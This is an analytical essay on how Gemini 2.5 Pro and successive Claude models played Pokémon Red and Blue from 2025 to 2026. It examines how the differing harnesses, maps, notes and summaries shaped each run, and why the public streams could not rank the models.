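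The second run took half as long as the first, even though its route should have made it slower. In the first run, Gemini sailed to Cinnabar Island from Pallet Town. In the second, it went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor dungeon where the player pushes boulders down holes to block fast currents. *Gemini 2.5* calls it probably the hardest dungeon in the game. With only one run on each side, luck could also account for some of the difference, though cutting the number of actions by almost two thirds would take unusual luck.

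The second run answered the doubt about the first by showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish the game with a fixed harness and no human intervention. But Zhang had built the harness with knowledge of the whole game, including its boulder puzzles, so the run didn't test how Gemini would cope with a game Zhang had never seen it play.

### Goals that lasted for days

Google's team credits Gemini with "remarkable long-term task coherence", and some of the examples support this. To clear a path with Cut during the first run, Gemini had to finish a quest aboard a ship, work out which Pokémon could learn the move, catch one, add it to the team and teach it. To get Flash, it had to catch ten different kinds of Pokémon, go back to find the man who hands over the item, and swap a suitable Pokémon into the team. Each step could take many actions, and battles and injuries interrupted the work.

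In a separate run, Gemini started with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, and lost to Misty, the second gym leader, who uses water Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, which are both strong against water Pokémon. The two gained about 25 levels in total, and Gemini won the rematch.

The harness showed Gemini its current goals at every turn, so these examples don't show the model remembering a plan for a day on its own. Gemini still had to write a sensible goal, leave it in place until it had achieved it, and choose actions that served it. Those abilities are a considerable part of coherence, and Claude had often failed at them.

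Zhang's harness also created a trap on the Cycling Road, where a slope pushes the character south whenever nothing is in the way. It left a delay between button presses, which made it impossible to climb out of two tiles, and Gemini got stuck on one of them. Gemini spent four hours trying to walk out, use an Escape Rope and use the move Dig, none of which can work there. Then it thought of Fly, which carries the character to any town it has already visited. The Google team points out that a normal game can't produce this trap, so Gemini couldn't have memorised the solution. It would have known what Fly does, but it had to work out that Fly could get it off the tile.

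### Failures that survived the help

Gemini still lost a great deal of time to errors that a map and a route planner could not correct. For example, it tended to repeat old actions when its history grew long. *Gemini 2.5* explains this tendency by distinguishing between retrieving a fact from a long text and using the text to plan something new.

That may be only part of the explanation, since the benchmark results in the same report show that retrieval also gets worse as texts get longer. On MRCR-V2, a test of picking out the right passage from several similar ones in a long text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% on texts of up to about 128,000 tokens and 16.4% at a million. Zhang introduced his summaries to send fewer tokens, but they also helped by keeping the history short.

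False beliefs were a more persistent problem. In Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way into Saffron City until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the originals. Gemini mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to hand it over. The Tea never appeared on the screen or in the game-state text, so the error must have come from memorised knowledge.

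Google's team calls the worst form of this "context poisoning". Once a false statement was in both the goals and a summary, every new message repeated it to Gemini in several places. Gemini reasoned from it, and the next summary was likely to preserve it. Gemini once suggested that walking into a house and out again might make a guard move aside. It also adopted the blackout strategy that had kept Claude in Mt. Moon. The two models had different harnesses, but both harnesses had kept a mistaken belief in the model's context.

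Guidance Gemini was supposed to catch such errors, but the Google team found that it sometimes caused them. This is not very surprising, because it read the same poisoned context as the player and had the same training, in which the original game and its remakes were presumably mixed together. The pathfinder could check a route against map data taken directly from the emulator, but Guidance Gemini had no comparable source for checking claims such as whether a guard wanted tea.

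The instruction to play as a newcomer prevented some of these errors, and in the second run Gemini avoided several of the mix-ups with other games. The instruction could not prevent Gemini from forming false beliefs while playing.

Gemini also played worse when its Pokémon were low on health or had nearly used up their moves. Its reasoning kept repeating that it had to heal the team or escape from the dungeon at once, and it sometimes stopped using its pathfinder for long stretches, just when a quick route out would have helped most. Google's team calls this state "agent panic", and it happened often enough for viewers on Twitch to recognise it. The evidence is observational, and some of the poor play may have been due to the position itself, since a weak team deep in a cave is hard for any player to manage. But that wouldn't explain why Gemini stopped using a tool that was still available.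 Perhaps the repeated warnings filled the recent history and drew the model's attention away from the rest of its context.

Several of these weaknesses appeared together at the end of the second run. Viewers counted seven attempts at the Elite Four and the champion, with a team that had a smaller level advantage than in the first run. After some defeats, Gemini spent many hours going through Victory Road again, although it had already reached the far side and could have flown there. It used the item Full Heal as though it restored health, but it only cures conditions such as poison and sleep. Gemini could describe the item correctly when asked directly. In one attempt, the champion had one Pokémon left, and Gemini lost because it didn't revive its only strong fighter, even though it had the items to do so and had just been using them.

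## Why the 2025 runs do not rank Claude and Gemini

On 18 April 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, posted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned its fifth badge and that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". That model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch* reproduced the post and covered the two streams as a race.

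The action counts made Gemini's lead look even larger. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, published the day after Kilpatrick's post, puts Gemini at about 68,000 actions and Claude at about 215,000. Gemini had gone nearly twice as far through the game in about a third of the actions. Bradshaw still concluded that nobody could tell from this comparison which model was better.

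Actions are a poor unit for comparing the runs. *Gemini 2.5* warns that other agents may define an action differently, and the count leaves out the reasoning of helper models such as Gemini's pathfinder.

### The same parts, built differently

Bradshaw lists the kinds of help that both harnesses gave, including annotated screenshots, game-state text, summaries and a critic. Nearly every part worked differently in the two harnesses, although the list makes them sound alike.

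| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Red | Gemini 2.5 Pro on Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the screenshot | coordinates and walkable tiles | a grid |
| Map | walkable tiles on the current screen only | all explored tiles, with their type and a count of visits |
| Help with routes | navigator: ordinary software, visible tiles only | pathfinder: another instance of Gemini, whole explored maps (from 14 April) |
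| Help with boulder puzzles | none on record | a specialised instance of Gemini (from Victory Road) |
| Notes | free-form knowledge base, later separate files | a list of goals, no free-form notes |
| Summaries | every 30 actions at launch | every 100 turns, condensed every 1,000 |
| Critic | after each summary | every 25 turns |
| Changes by the developer | memory system rebuilt between runs | throughout the first run |

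The table is probably incomplete. Neither developer had published the full code and prompts behind his stream, and because the two worked independently, Bradshaw thought it safe to assume there were more differences.

Some aids made both models look better by about the same amount, so they don't bias the comparison much. For example, both harnesses gave the character's location as text. The anonymous tester for *Research Notes* found that without this text the models freely made up a location and acted on it. Even with the text, they sometimes rejected the location as wrong until the prompt specified that it came from the game's memory. The aids for navigation, maps and notes bias the comparison more.

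### Navigation

Both models had trouble getting around obstacles, and Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better tool for this. Claude could choose any reachable tile on the screen, and its navigator would move the character there. Gemini worked out most of its moves itself, and its pathfinder could make mistakes because it was another language model.

A critic in the comments under Bradshaw's article strongly disagreed. The navigator could reach only tiles visible on the Game Boy screen, which is ten tiles wide and nine high. Claude needed a rough idea of where to go before the tool was useful, and it still had to solve the hard part, which was getting around walls. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route to a point halfway across a map. The critic didn't think it mattered much that the pathfinder was a language model, because its prompt told it exactly which algorithm to follow. That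 detail seems to be wrong, since *Gemini 2.5* says the prompt left the algorithm open. But the pathfinder solved the Rocket Hideout maze in one go, which supports the critic's main point.

Suppose an exit lies 30 tiles to the east, behind a long wall whose only gap is 20 tiles to the north, and neither the exit nor the gap is on the screen. Claude has to decide to walk north instead of toward the exit, and keep to that decision for several navigator commands in a row. If Gemini has already seen the area, it only has to give the pathfinder the exit's coordinates, and the pathfinder returns a route that includes the detour. A viewer might conclude that Gemini is better at sticking to a plan, although the pathfinder handled the detour for it.

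The critic has the stronger case for mazes, though Bradshaw's is reasonable for short walks. The navigator's value also depended on the rest of the harness. In the tests described in *Research Notes*, Claude at first almost never used a similar tool because it couldn't tell which tile had which coordinates. Writing the coordinates on the screenshot helped, but Claude still used the tool only occasionally, and *Research Notes* describes it as mostly a convenience for people watching. *Research Notes* also says that the navigator on the Claude stream hid much of the model's weakness at finding its way. Both observations could be true, since the stream's harness was more refined.

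When Zhang added the pathfinder, Gemini was already in the Rocket Hideout, further into the game than Claude 3.7 Sonnet is known to have got. The pathfinder may have helped Gemini a great deal after that, but Gemini's original lead must have come from something else in the harness, from the model or from luck.

### Maps

The models of early 2025 also couldn't make usable maps for themselves. *Research Notes* describes a test in which they were asked to draw their surroundings in text characters. The maps were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. When Claude stood in the tall grass of Viridian Forest, an early maze of trees, it drew almost solid forest. The models still couldn't produce a credible map when the screenshot was replaced with accurate data from the game's memory about which tiles block movement.

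Bradshaw reported the same tester's early impression that Gemini was notably better than Claude at generating a map. The fuller notes, published two days later, describe all three models as hopeless at any navigation harder than walking in a straight line. Any advantage Gemini had at mapping was small compared with the advantage of having the harness draw the map.

Of the differences in the table, the minimap most clearly favoured Gemini. Claude's overlay covered only the current screen, so Claude had to use its own judgement to record anything beyond the edge in its notes. In Cerulean City, for example, Claude missed the way out for days because it had marked the house on the route as "explored" without seeing the back half. Zhang's minimap would probably have left that half blank, because it recorded which tiles had come into view, regardless of whether Gemini thought it had finished exploring.

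The map also accounted for some of what looked like long-run coherence. Gemini could read from the visit counts where it had been, so it could stop searching a dead end and move on to new ground without remembering its earlier search.

It is harder to say how much a map would have helped Claude. The tester built a partial substitute, which drew green boxes on tiles the character had visited recently and, after a long period without progress, blue boxes on every tile it had ever visited. The boxes mostly didn't change where Claude went. The blue boxes worked better once the prompt told Claude to use them for a depth-first search, which means following one branch to its end and then returning to the last fork. Claude made a credible attempt at this in Viridian Forest but lost confidence just short of the exit. The boxes appeared only on the screenshot, so Claude still couldn't see the whole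 forest. But the result suggests that a record of visited tiles is not enough if the model doesn't use it well.

### Notes and goals

On paper, Claude had the better arrangement for notes, since it could write down whatever it liked and Gemini could not.

Free-form notes may not have favoured Claude in practice. A commenter under *Research Notes* noticed that whenever Claude was stuck for a long time, it kept writing down wrong ideas about what to do. When it tried the right thing, the solution seemed easy, so it wrote at most one note about it. The number of notes on a subject therefore reflected how long Claude had failed at it, and wrong ideas dominated the file. The tester suggested a similar cause. A model without direct memory has no information about how long a puzzle took, so nothing in particular prompts it to record the answer.

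For example, the player must board a ship, the *S.S. Anne*, to get the move Cut. Claude was told to walk "up the gangplank" and wrote a note to try pressing up when it was near the ship, but the character has to walk down. Claude spent days on the ship and the search for it, partly because of this note. It followed its notes faithfully, which is usually a sign of coherence, but this one was wrong.

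Gemini's fixed list of goals left less room for this kind of clutter. After a long battle or detour, Gemini could also see from the list what it had been trying to do. But both designs preserved mistakes as well as plans. Gemini's false beliefs about the Tea, for example, lasted for many hours. The commenter doubted that notes made much difference for any model, because the model's basic instincts stay the same and lead it to make the same error whenever the situation recurs.

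### How a maze wears away a plan

The navigation aids also help indirectly, because a model that gets out of a maze quickly has less time to lose track of its goal. This indirect effect could be as important as the direct one.

By the time a model in a maze has to summarise its history, most of the record is about walls and ladders, and its reason for entering the maze may be a single line near the top. If one summary leaves that line out, later summaries can't recover it.

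An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model enters a cave with a plan for the other side. The harness calls for a summary every 50 steps, and the plan survives each summary with probability 0.9. If the cave takes 1,000 steps, the plan has to survive 20 summaries:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The plan has a 12% chance of lasting until the exit. If the same model has a pathfinder that cuts the cave to 50 steps, the plan has to last through only one summary, so its chance rises to 90%.

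A viewer would see one agent that usually forgets its plan and another that usually remembers it, even though both use the same equally forgetful model. To reach 90% in the 1,000-step cave without a pathfinder, a model would have to preserve the plan with a probability of about 0.995 at each summary, which means losing it roughly one nineteenth as often as this model does. On the stream, that very large improvement in the model would look the same as an ordinary improvement in the tools.

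The interval between summaries has a similar effect. With the same invented probability of 0.9, a plan would have a 3% chance of lasting 1,000 steps with a summary every 30 actions, as on the Claude stream at launch, and a 35% chance with Gemini's interval of 100. This probably overstates the difference, since a summary that covers more events may lose more of them.

Real plans are more likely to survive than the example suggests. Claude's knowledge base and Gemini's goals were both kept outside the summaries, and a model can often reconstruct a lost plan from its knowledge of the game. The summaries also aren't independent of each other, because a plan that the model mentions often is more likely to be kept than one it hasn't thought about for hours. Losing a bad plan can even help, and Claude might have left Mt. Moon much sooner if it had lost its file on the blackout strategy.

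Still, the mazes on the streams were far longer than 1,000 steps. Claude's 78-hour crossing of Mt. Moon took around 19,500 actions, or about 650 summaries at one every 30 actions. Even if a plan had a 99% chance of surviving each summary, it would have less than a 0.2% chance of surviving them all. Claude must have either kept any plan it still had on leaving the cave in its notes or thought of it again.

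### The tree outside Cerulean City, and luck

The harnesses did not cause all the differences between the runs. After the third badge, the usual route leads east from Cerulean City, where a tree blocks the road until a Pokémon removes it with Cut. The tester for *Research Notes* believed that poor vision had almost certainly ended Claude's progress, because Claude couldn't tell the cuttable tree from the ordinary trees around it. Claude had cut the tree at the third gym, but that tree stands more or less alone. The tester speculated that Claude's trouble recognizing the tree might be the only reason Gemini had gone further, but admitted they had not tested whether Gemini could see the difference.

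A commenter replied that Gemini didn't need to see the tree on the stream. Zhang's harness read the trees from the game's memory and labelled them in the text. The commenter thought Gemini had better vision, because it sometimes picked out the right tree in a screenshot and Claude never did, but knew of no time when Gemini had used its vision on the stream.

The commenter also attributed Gemini's lead to its having memorised the whole walkthrough of the game, while Claude didn't know what to do after the third badge. This could matter a lot at the tree, because a model that doesn't remember that the road east begins behind it may search the city for another exit. Gemini's recall was far from perfect, as the Tea shows, but a rough memory of the order of events would be enough here.

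Even this difference may not come entirely from the models. Hershey's system prompt discouraged Claude from relying on its knowledge of the game, whereas Gemini was free to do so in the first run. Nobody seems to have published a test in which both models answered the same questions about the route. Gemini may have known more, or Claude may have known nearly as much but used it less.

The tree doesn't fully explain Claude's stall either. *Research Notes* also describes Claude as stuck in a loop at Mt. Moon, where it got lost, had its Diglett dig back to the start and tried again. It had done this more than 100 times. Claude might have gone looking for another way forward because it didn't recognise the tree, but it would still have had to get through the cave to try the tree again.

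Luck is difficult to measure because each stream followed a single playthrough. In the tester's trial, o3 walked straight to the stairs of the game's first room, a bedroom, on one of several attempts, but the models usually took 50 to 70 actions to find them, and sometimes more. If the same model can vary that much in one room, a single run through dozens of larger areas gives only a rough idea of its average performance. Some of the variation may cancel out over a long game, but a false belief that delays a model by three days is harder to offset.

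### Three models on one harness

The trial behind *Research Notes* was the closest to a fair comparison in the spring of 2025. The tester, a friend of Bradshaw's, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red using the simplified harness that Hershey had published. The tester wanted to compare the models and to see how far a model could get if it made most of the decisions itself and received only help the tester considered fair, such as with vision and long-term memory.

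The tester kept adding to the harness. Besides the grid and the boxes for visited tiles, the models got a tool for permanently labelling places on the map, for example to note which room a door led to. This stopped them from forgetting where the healing centre was. But a model sometimes labelled bare ground as an entrance, and the label could distract it for hundreds of actions. The tester also coloured blocked tiles red, open ones cyan and characters maroon, and finally added a critic, which helped more than it hurt.

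The three versions of the harness differed slightly. Claude received its text in about seven pieces, followed by the screenshot. Gemini seemed to need all the text joined before the image, or it would sometimes miss the image. o3 did not reliably read information returned by a tool call, so the tester moved it to a separate message. These adjustments were sensible, since a format that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage. But o3's runs also used more tokens and so needed summaries more often, which could affect the kind of memory that the trial might have tested.

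All three models had terrible vision. They usually headed for the bed or a potted plant in the first room, which they confidently identified as the staircase. Even with the coloured overlay, they would mistake open ground for a building and search it for a door. Gemini did somewhat better than Claude and noticed exits and healing centres more consistently. All three also mistook an assistant in the laboratory for Professor Oak and spent hundreds of actions on the mistake, despite having the information that the player meets Oak in the grass outside town.

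o3 had both the best and some of the worst moments. In the run where it found the stairs at once, it also remembered the opening of the game correctly. Then it recorded the wrong position for the balls that hold the first Pokémon, two tiles to the left of where they really were, and searched the wrong part of the laboratory for hundreds of actions. On another occasion, it spent 800 actions and about $100 convinced that something else was a healing centre. Its memory for earlier context was the best of the three, and this made the problem worse, because it remembered its mistakes as firmly as everything else.

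Claude saw the least, but it was noticeably better at stopping to say that its earlier assumptions were wrong. This makes it hard to rank the models by which one "stays coherent longer," because o3 kept its beliefs more consistent with one another, while Claude was quicker to correct beliefs that didn't match the game.

The tester would not rank Claude above Gemini, given Claude's weaker vision, but was also not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better on the same harness. If Gemini was better, the tester thought the reason might be a fluke, such as being able to see one tree.

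This verdict is weakly supported. The notes omit the number of runs per model and include no table of milestones. The prompt and tools changed during testing, so two models may have faced the same room under different conditions. Most of the evidence comes from the first hour or two of the game. About 2,000 steps cost some $30 and typically got a model as far as the next town or into Viridian Forest, and the tester was reluctant to spend an estimated $1,500 to get through Mt. Moon. A trial of that length can show how a model handles a false belief over a few hundred actions, but not whether it would sustain a plan for weeks.

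The trial also had a floor effect, meaning the task was so hard that all the models did badly and their results couldn't show which was better. Models that needed dozens of actions to leave a bedroom had little chance to show any difference in planning. The trial makes it doubtful that the Gemini model was as far ahead of Claude as its stream was, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

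One reader's tests on FireRed, a remake of the game, did find a clear gap between models of different sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made bad plans but carried them out fairly well. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed even with a correct plan, and once reasoned that because a character was below it, it should move up to talk to them. Pokémon could evidently distinguish strong models from weak ones in 2025, although the streams could not show which of the two strong models was better.

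### What counts as a win

When Gemini finished the game on 2 May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, posted "What a finish!" BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes the post and his earlier joke that Google was working on "API, Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". PhoneArena reported that Pichai got laughs and applause when he repeated the joke at Google's I/O conference that month.

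Bradshaw thought Google's employees were too willing to present the run as a win over Claude. A commenter called this a straw man, since nobody at Google had claimed that the run was a rigorous test. Judging by the quoted posts, the commenter has a point, because the only direct comparison, Kilpatrick's, includes the caveat about the harness in the same sentence. Even so, setting five badges beside three encourages people to see a ranking, and a short caveat doesn't show how much the harnesses differed. In its report on Gemini's win, TechRadar said that finishing first did not automatically make Gemini better.

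Zhang went further than Kilpatrick. On his page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he asks viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark and declines to say which model is better, because each had different tools and received different information. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." His refusal to rank the models is well supported. His explanation on Reddit is plausible, but it is a guess, and by April nobody had run Claude in his harness to check it.

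Bradshaw wanted a stricter test in which models play mostly on their own, without specialised tools. The argument is that a test with enough scaffolding measures the scaffolding. Finishing the game is also not very impressive, since a small neural network trained specifically for Pokémon Red had already done so that February. A commenter mentioned a conventional program that had finished in under 1 hour 49 minutes in 2017, faster than the human record at the time. Bradshaw added that Pokémon results would not be impressive until models stopped wasting tens of thousands of steps on modest progress, and joked in a footnote about moving the goalposts.

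Others thought this undervalued what Gemini had done. The commenter who had objected to the straw man asked why it wasn't a win for a model to get so far with fairly light scaffolding. This commenter also thought it unfair to require everyone to use something like Claude's harness, because that harness was not public and Claude itself was stuck in Mt. Moon. Another pointed out that Gemini, unlike the specialised programs, had not been made for the game. After the first completion, a third reader defended Zhang's interventions, arguing that companies that use AI also have developers who notice where it goes wrong and add special handling.

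This is a good defence of the run as an achievement. A general-purpose model with some purpose-built software finished a long game, which no such model was known to have done before. But the defence doesn't help to rank Gemini against Claude, because it relies on accepting the developer's work as a legitimate part of the result, and the two developers had done different work.

Bradshaw's minimal harness would have removed that problem, but in early 2025 it would mostly have ranked the models on vision, because they could barely interpret the screen without an overlay and text from the game's memory. Testing their long-run coherence required a harness that could get them past the first few rooms.

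A more useful test at that stage would have put both models in the same well-equipped harness. Karten and colleagues later did something similar with newer models, and in June 2025 Zhang had also listed future runs "with a different LLM for comparison, e.g. Claude or o3". Even that comparison would not have been perfectly neutral, because he had spent weeks building tools to deal with Gemini's mistakes, and Claude's were somewhat different.

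## Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 on Pokémon Red, 2025 to 2026

Hershey relaunched the Claude stream on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Over the following year, he had a series of new Claude models play the same game. He kept adjusting the harness, but much less than Zhang did his, and he mostly left the models alone when they got stuck. These runs come closer than any other public runs to a natural experiment on the models themselves.

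### Better notes, same three badges

Anthropic's announcement of the two models, *Claude 4*, used Pokémon to illustrate a claim about memory. Anthropic said that when developers let Opus 4 write to files, it became good at creating and maintaining "memory files", which improved its long-term awareness of a task and its coherence. A picture showed a "Navigation Guide" that the model had written while playing Red. The announcement gave no figure for Opus 4's progress in the game, although Anthropic had charted 3.7 Sonnet's progress badge by badge three months earlier.

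Hershey told Wired that Opus 4 had won three badges, the same number as 3.7 Sonnet. On the public stream, Opus 4 still had not won a fourth after about 380 hours and 54,000 actions.

The stream also used a different memory system from the one in the announcement. The harness created a single memory file for Opus 4. Hershey considered this much better than the setup for 3.7 Sonnet, which could make as many files as it wanted and usually did worse as a result. So the stream did not directly test Anthropic's claim about memory files. Even if the claim is true, memory files might not help a model that couldn't find the way forward.

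Hershey did see one change in the model's memory. He told viewers that Opus 4 was so much better at keeping track of things that it became "more distressed when it can't figure things out". He said it was well aware when it had spent 100 steps on a problem, and he had to persuade it that nothing was wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seldom shown such awareness. But keeping better track of its failures often didn't lead Opus 4 to a better approach.

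Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made no real progress in the story either, although they took less time to reach the point where they got stuck. That point seems to be later in the game than it was for 3.7 Sonnet, but badge counts don't show the difference. Claude models spent months at the Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym, both in Celadon City, which 3.7 Sonnet is not known to have reached.

### Opus 4.5, obstacle by obstacle

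Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, played the early game so smoothly that viewers wondered whether Anthropic had solved Claude's main problems. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, whereas 3.7 Sonnet's first crossing in Run 2 had taken around 19,500 actions. (On this stream, a step is the same as an action.)

Opus 4.5 then reached Celadon City, where another tree that has to be removed with Cut blocks the way to the fourth gym. It spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, circling the gym. It tried to walk through walls, and because it had connected Cut with getting inside, it also tried to cut through the roof. It eventually left without getting in and went to the Rocket Hideout, where it spent 9,000 steps stuck near one spot. When it returned to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the tree almost immediately.

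Opus 4.5 took roughly 29,000 steps before Silph Co., and at least 21,000 of them went to the circling and the 13,000 steps that followed. If those figures are right, it needed fewer than 8,000 steps for everything before the gym, including three badges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed about 35,000 actions to win the third badge.

The table breaks down Opus 4.5's run up to about step 230,000, when it was stuck in Victory Road. The figures for individual obstacles come from *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, which Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote.

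| Part of the run | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else, including Victory Road so far | about 31,000 | 13% |

Two buildings took up 70% of the run. In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 needed the Card Key, which lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the office. The model treated items on the ground as worthless and often missed them, even though the harness labelled them. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks. It rarely noticed the key and often mistook it for an irrelevant character when it did. It eventually picked up the key on another trip through the building, for no clear reason, after many viewers had given up hope.

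Opus 4.5 kept the same goal through some 50,000 steps of searching, a kind of coherence that 3.7 Sonnet often lacked. But it also kept a false belief that made the goal almost unreachable, and the search never led it to question that belief.

Opus 4.5 did much better in the Safari Zone than Hershey and viewers had feared. It got through by searching systematically and writing down what it had covered. It found the move Surf but walked past the Gold Teeth, which it had to exchange for Strength, even though it had mentioned them earlier.

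In Cinnabar Mansion, Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which switch positions opened which doors, and it kept recording wrong conclusions in its notes and then relying on them. *A Year Late* calls this a "multi-month saga", which is probably an exaggeration. By one viewer's figures, Opus 4.5 took 59 days to reach Victory Road, including the weeks it spent in Silph Co.

### Opus 4.6 and the switch on the floor

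Hershey reset the run when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The new model reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, or nine days. Silph Co. and Cinnabar Mansion accounted for 45 of the 50 days it saved. Until it reached those buildings, some viewers were not sure it was an improvement.

So the ratio of the two totals is a poor guide to how much better Opus 4.6 was in general. Most of its lead came from two places where Opus 4.5 repeated the same mistaken ideas for weeks and Opus 4.6 didn't. Over the rest of the game, Opus 4.6 was only about five days faster.

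Opus 4.6 then got stuck in Victory Road for months. The switches for the boulders look like small circles on the cave floor, and according to *A Year Late*, the model couldn't see them. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possible positions for that, and it began to doubt that there was a switch.

A commenter on the article who had watched the run disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5, could see that the tile looked different from the others. Opus 4.6 sometimes said the tile might be a switch, but more often it took the tile for "floor decoration" or for an item, and it tended to ignore items. It rarely thought to find the target before it started pushing, and when it did, a ladder or an open tile soon distracted it. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles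 until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

The commenter concluded that the apparent vision problem was mostly a failure of reasoning and strategy, along with poor visual memory. This account is more convincing, because a model can't describe a tile it doesn't see. Clearer vision would still have helped, since a model that immediately recognises the circle as a switch doesn't need to remember a note about it.

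### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Opus 4.7 beat the champion in May 2026, after about 325 hours. After a similar time, Opus 4.5 was in its second week in Silph Co. Before Opus 4.7 won, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue several times, most recently with a harness comparable to Claude's.

*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* argues that Opus 4.7 finished the game because of several smaller improvements combined, rather than a big leap in intelligence. *On getting unstuck*, a post from the same month, also finds no clear moment at which Claude went from stumbling around to winning. One would expect this in a game with a fixed set of barriers, since a model that can pass all but one may stay in Victory Road indefinitely, while a slightly better model finishes.

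### What the newer models did better

The improvement in vision is the easiest to demonstrate. In early 2025, every model that Bradshaw's friend tested had trouble with the laboratory screen where the player chooses a first Pokémon, and some accepted the wrong one by accident. Opus 4.5 had no difficulty with it and recognised gyms and healing centres as soon as they appeared. Opus 4.7 could also see the switches in Victory Road.

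Opus 4.7 still sometimes misread what was on screen. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. It could also see a switch and still get stuck on the puzzle. In one case, its notes and stored screenshots both placed the switch to the left of the boulder, yet it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

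The newer models also made better use of their notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had often ignored its notes, and even recent events still in its context. Opus 4.5 could refer back to roughly the last 15 minutes of play, and if it had written down how to do something, it could usually do it again. For example, it planned poorly and left the Gold Teeth behind on its first visit to the Safari Zone. After finishing Cinnabar Mansion, it realised that it would need Strength, followed its notes back through the Safari Zone and quickly fetched the teeth. Its notes kept the mistake from ending the run.

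A model's ability to leave loops is harder to measure. Opus 4.5 was better than its predecessors at noticing when events in its context were repeating, but it still circled the Celadon gym for four days. Opus 4.7 gave up sooner. When it couldn't get past the "conveyor belt" in Silph Co., it did something else and solved the problem after it came back.

This readiness to leave also slowed Opus 4.7 down. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it went to fetch Flash, which the harness's overlay made unnecessary. A viewer who plotted the milestones found that it often entered a dungeon, then completed tasks elsewhere before finishing it. It could have solved many of these dungeons in one visit, so much of the travel between them was unnecessary. Trying another tactic within a puzzle was useful, but leaving usually didn't help when the puzzle contained everything needed to solve it.

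The fourth improvement was in what viewers called tunnel vision. Opus 4.5 saw and reasoned worse when it thought it was close to its goal. In the Rocket Hideout, it lost 9,000 steps at a spot where the elevator it wanted was to the right, but the only way forward was over two spin tiles to the left. It stood there dozens of times and seemed to notice the spin tiles fewer than five times. It sometimes mistook a stretch of grey wall for the elevator, although it had seen the real one earlier. This problem had faded considerably by Opus 4.7. *A Year Late* shows a later Claude, apparently in a similar maze, noticing an area off to one side, keeping to its notes and trying every option in turn. It didn't succeed on its first try, but it was much faster than Opus 4.5.

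Planning also improved, at least at the end of the game. Opus 4.5 had not tried to do two things at once or prepare for anything beyond its next task. After narrowly losing to the champion, Opus 4.7 bought medicine and revives, and it used a revive in the final battle. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost one of its attempts because it failed to use a revive.

### The notes after 14,000 steps

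In *Agent Harness Design*, published in April 2026, Anthropic compares the notes of two models that had each played for 14,000 steps.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 31 | 10, sorted into directories |
| Progress | still in the second town | three badges |
| Typical content | what characters in the game had said | lessons from its own failures |

Two of Sonnet 3.5's files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. In the one Anthropic reproduces, the model wrote that Caterpie is not poisonous and Weedle is, and called this "crucial for future encounters and battles". The distinction is correct but wouldn't help a player leave town.

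Opus 4.6 kept a file of lessons learned, including what to do in situations that might recur. In one entry, it wrote that Bellsprout could put a Pokémon to sleep and then trap it with Wrap, and advised using Bite to knock Bellsprout out first. In another, it noted that the bag holds only 20 items and recommended throwing away unneeded TMs (items that teach a move) before entering a dungeon.

The notes clearly differ in quality, but it's harder to say how much of the progress that explains. A model that hasn't left the second town has no gym battles or mazes to learn from, so its poor notes are partly a result of its slow progress, as well as a possible cause. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether both models had the same harness. And the article advises developers to let Claude manage its own memory, so Anthropic had reason to choose examples that contrast sharply.

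The same article has better-controlled evidence from another task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic let three models summarise their own history when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for summarising, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The newer models may also have been better at searching, so memory may not explain the whole gain. But the extra room helped Opus 4.5 and not Sonnet 4.5, which fits the stream, where Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at three badges and Opus 4.5 got further.

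### What Hershey added and removed

Hershey keeps a public record of his changes to the harness. Joshua Levine, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, quoted the entry for Opus 4.5, and accounts by viewers cover most of the rest. He gave Claude this additional help:

- For Opus 4.5, the navigator learned to cross water with Surf and to use the side entrances of gates. It also stopped routing Claude over spin and teleport tiles, which Claude had been hitting by accident with no way of knowing why.
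- Also for Opus 4.5, the harness waited until the character had stopped spinning before it took the next screenshot.
- For Opus 4.7, one new tool enlarged a chosen part of the screen, and another saved screenshots, or parts of them, for later reference.
- Opus 4.7 could also queue longer sequences of buttons in one step, and it could press A several times in a row in conversations and menus.

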